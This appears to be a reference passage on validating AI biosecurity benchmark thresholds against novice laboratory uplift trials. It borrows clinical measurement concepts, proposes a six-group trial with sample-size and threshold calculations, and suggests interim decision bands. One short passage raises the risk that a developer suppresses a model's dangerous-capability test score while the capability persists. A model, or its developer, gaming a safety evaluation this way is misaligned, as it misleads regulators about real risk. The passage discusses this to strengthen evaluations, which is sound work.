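Researchers who use patient questionnaires have to decide how large a change in score matters. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) gave an influential answer in *Measurement of Health Status*. Patients with chronic heart or lung disease filled in questionnaires over several visits and said whether they had got better or worse, and by how much. Among those who reported a small change, scores had moved by about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. Half a point therefore became the minimal important difference, the smallest change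 that patients notice and care about.

The anchor here is the patients' own report of how they have changed. If sick people average 3 on the questionnaire and healthy people average 6, we know scores vary with illness, but not whether a half-point improvement is worth having.

A hazard test could use novices' laboratory success as its anchor. Suppose a regulator cares about any rise of five percentage points or more in that success, and a trial finds that novices succeed five points more often with a model that scores 50% on the test than with one that scores 40%. In that part of the scale, ten points would be the smallest difference in test scores that matters. The smallest difference that matters might be smaller or larger elsewhere on the scale, since a rise in score from 10% to 20% might not help anyone.

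Anchors can be unreliable too. Patients who feel well today may exaggerate how much they have improved, and another anchor, such as how far they can walk, may lead to a different conclusion. A laboratory result is less subjective, but the choice of task could matter just as much. In the Active Site trial, using cell culture as the anchor would have led to a more worrying conclusion than using cloning.

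### When a reliable sign misleads

A measure can predict an outcome well and still be a poor guide to action. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, so doctors expected them to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial in which the drugs increased deaths. Of 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

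A hazard score could misstate a model's uplift. Newer models tend to score higher and to understand muddled questions better. If uplift comes mostly from that understanding, a developer could lower a model's virology score by removing material from its training data and leave its users almost as capable as before. Or a model might give excellent answers to test questions but encourage novices' bad ideas in conversation, so its score would overstate its uplift.

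A score can also lose its meaning once it determines whether a company can release a model, because the company then has a reason to keep the score low. Götting warns that a developer could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability continues to grow. Keeping the questions private would make this harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions were any good.

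Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for a substitute measure. Applied to hazard tests, it would require that

P(user succeeds | score, model) = P(user succeeds | score)

Once we know a model's score, also knowing which model it is should not help us predict how well its users will do. No real test is likely to meet this condition exactly, but researchers can check how badly a test fails it by giving novices two models with the same score and comparing how well the novices do with each.

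### A trial with models across the range

The following design is this reference's proposal, not a published protocol. Researchers would recruit novices who fit a stated threat model, randomly assign them to six groups, and give them harmless laboratory tasks like those in the Active Site trial. Assessors wouldn't know which group each novice was in.

| Group | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
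| Internet only | Shows what novices can do without a model |
| Model scoring about 25% on the VCT | Shows whether a model near the expert baseline adds anything |
| Model scoring about 40% | Repeats the level of the mid-2025 trial |
| Model scoring about 50% | Helps to show where the curve bends |
| Model scoring about 60% | Measures uplift near the top of recent scores |
| Written advice from human virologists | Tests whether expert advice is enough |

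The weaker models would have to be old or small, because the latest models score far higher. Downloadable models would be convenient, because researchers can keep an exact copy for the whole trial. All the models should first answer the same questions, since published VCT scores come from different question sets.

Each group would use a single model throughout. In contrast, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the last new model in its trial arrived on day 35 of 39.

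The virologists would answer questions through a chat window like the other groups'. They would see only what the participants sent them and couldn't visit the laboratory. The group they advise tests the last premise of the expert-adviser argument, that a novice with an expert adviser would succeed often enough to matter. If these novices do no better than the control group, then written expert advice isn't enough for these tasks, and a model's matching an expert's score is no reason to expect it to help novices with them. If they do much better, the premise becomes far more credible, and we can see whether a model with an expert-level score helps as much as an expert does.

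Models might help novices more than experts do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports on internal studies by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting. Because a model answers immediately at any hour and a virologist may take a day to reply, the researchers should record how quickly advice arrives. Otherwise, they may attribute the benefit of faster replies to greater expertise.

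A better-funded study could add a second model that also scores 50% on the VCT but reached that score differently, for example through extra training on virology questions. If its users did much worse than those of the other 50% model, the VCT score would correlate poorly with uplift.

### How many people the trial would need

Let p₁ be the success rate in the control group and p₂ the rate with a model. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

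n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 6.6% of the control group completed all the core tasks. Doubling that rate gives 13.2%, so the term in square brackets is about 0.176, the squared difference is about 0.0044, and n is roughly 320. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Control group | With a model | Size of the effect | People per group |
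|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1.42 times | about 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 15 points | about 80 |
| 50% | 71% | 1.42 times | about 80 |

With 76 or 77 people per group, the Active Site trial was about the right size to detect a 15-point rise but far too small to detect a doubling.

As the last row shows, researchers need about 80 people per group, instead of 1,500, to detect an effect of 1.42 if they choose an intermediate step that half the control group can complete. But an intermediate step is further from the real obstacle. A sensible compromise would be to fit the curve using the intermediate step and also report success on the whole workflow, with a warning about how uncertain that second result is.

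Most studies are smaller than this. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies in interviews with practitioners, and the median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups and a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a study of that size could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 25% or more.

### From a fitted curve to a range of thresholds

Suppose the trial goes ahead and its main outcome is a task that 20% of the control group completes. Suppose also that a model scoring 20% on the VCT adds nothing, and that above this level the success rate rises in a straight line. The best-fitting line rises by 0.30 percentage points for each extra point of VCT score. If the decision-maker tolerates a rise of D points in novices' success, the threshold is

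t = 20 + D ÷ slope

With D = 10, the best estimate of the threshold is 53%. But the slope is uncertain. With 320 people in the control group and in each of the four model groups, its 95% interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.44. With 80 people in each, it would run from about 0.02 to 0.58. These intervals give very different ranges for the threshold:

| Tolerated rise in success | Best estimate | Range with 320 per group | Range with 80 per group |
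|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37% | 31% to 51% | 29% to off the scale |
| 10 points | 53% | 43% to 83% | 37% to off the scale |
| 15 points | 70% | 54% to off the scale | 46% to off the scale |

"Off the scale" means that even at a perfect score, the added success might not reach the tolerance. The smaller trial could still help a developer by showing that a threshold below 37% is implausible for a tolerance of 10 points, but it couldn't provide an upper limit for the threshold.

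The true uncertainty would be wider than these ranges, because the calculation assumes a straight line and leaves out uncertainty about how laboratory success changes the chance of an attack. A decision-maker who starts with a tolerance for yearly risk has to convert it into a tolerance for laboratory success, which adds the disagreements among forecasters described earlier. So even this fairly ambitious study would leave a range of possible thresholds, though that would be a big improvement on the present, when the threshold could be almost anywhere.

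### What stands in the way

The cost of a trial may be less of an obstacle than it seems. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. That is within the range of major benchmarks, although Götting describes the jump from benchmarks to trials as a "cost cliff". The disagreement is partly about reuse, since a benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model. METR replies that models now outscore the experts on most biology benchmarks within months, and that the benchmarks can then no longer rule much out.

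At the same cost per person, the six-group design would come to about $6 million with 80 people per group and $24 million with 320. Some costs are fixed, which would lower these totals, but the virologists' time would raise them. METR considers staffing a harder problem than funding. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and running one well requires people who are good at both operations and science.

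Trials are also hard to fit into release schedules. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. METR therefore suggests running trials about every six months, separately from release decisions, and using them to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each model. METR says this approach requires developers to be able to tighten safeguards after release. They can't do that for a model that anyone can download, because they can't take back the copies.

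A trial that finds uplift stays relevant longer than one that doesn't, because a null result provides little evidence about the next model. Another commenter on Götting's essay pointed out that if one model gives substantial uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether the safeguards work.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues show how hard it is to learn from earlier trials. Of the 16 studies they discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others. The researchers sorted the practitioners' problems into nine types and judged only one to be specific to language models: the model may change during the study through updates or new safety filters. Their proposed solutions include stored versions of models,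 shared libraries of tasks, common rules for control groups, and secure ways to handle sensitive results.

The government's announcement of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, doesn't mention uplift trials, though the lab might seem an obvious place to run them. The government promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times describes a second objective, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the announcement refers more generally to understanding and preventing biological threats.

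The AI Security Institute, a separate body, seems a more likely place for this work because it already tests models and has run laboratory studies. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same funding package gives the institute another £120 million.

### Bands to use in the meantime

Developers have to make decisions before anyone runs a trial like this. One partial answer is to replace the single cut score with three bands:

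- Ruled out: every plausible curve stays below the tolerance at this score.
- Undetermined: some plausible curves exceed the tolerance and others don't.
- Act: every plausible curve exceeds the tolerance.

In the example with 320 people per group and a tolerance of 10 points, the first band would end at 43% and the last would begin at 83%. A developer would know what to do with a model that scored 30% or 90%, and would know that the evidence was inconclusive for one that scored 60%.

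On current evidence, the undetermined band is very wide. A developer with a high tolerance can use the Active Site trial to put the mid-2025 models in the "ruled out" band. The trial can't show which band the models that now score 55% to 61% on the VCT belong in, or where the "act" band begins.

Safeguards that impose little burden and are easy to remove still make sense when a score falls in the undetermined band, for the reasons given earlier about the harm from a missed danger. METR also advises companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop, and to think in advance about which results would trigger them.

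The bands need expiry dates because the trial's participants were using 2025 tools, and a model with the same score might help people more now that they have had more practice. The test can also become less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. Two models could therefore have similar total scores but differ mainly on these harder tasks. A regulator might recalculate the bands every six months, using the harder tasks and the latest trial.

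A finding of "undetermined" could become permanent, because a developer that benefits from the uncertainty has little reason to pay for a trial that might end it. To avoid this, a regulator could set a deadline and say in advance what will happen if nobody has produced better evidence by then. For a model that anyone can download, the deadline would have to come before release.
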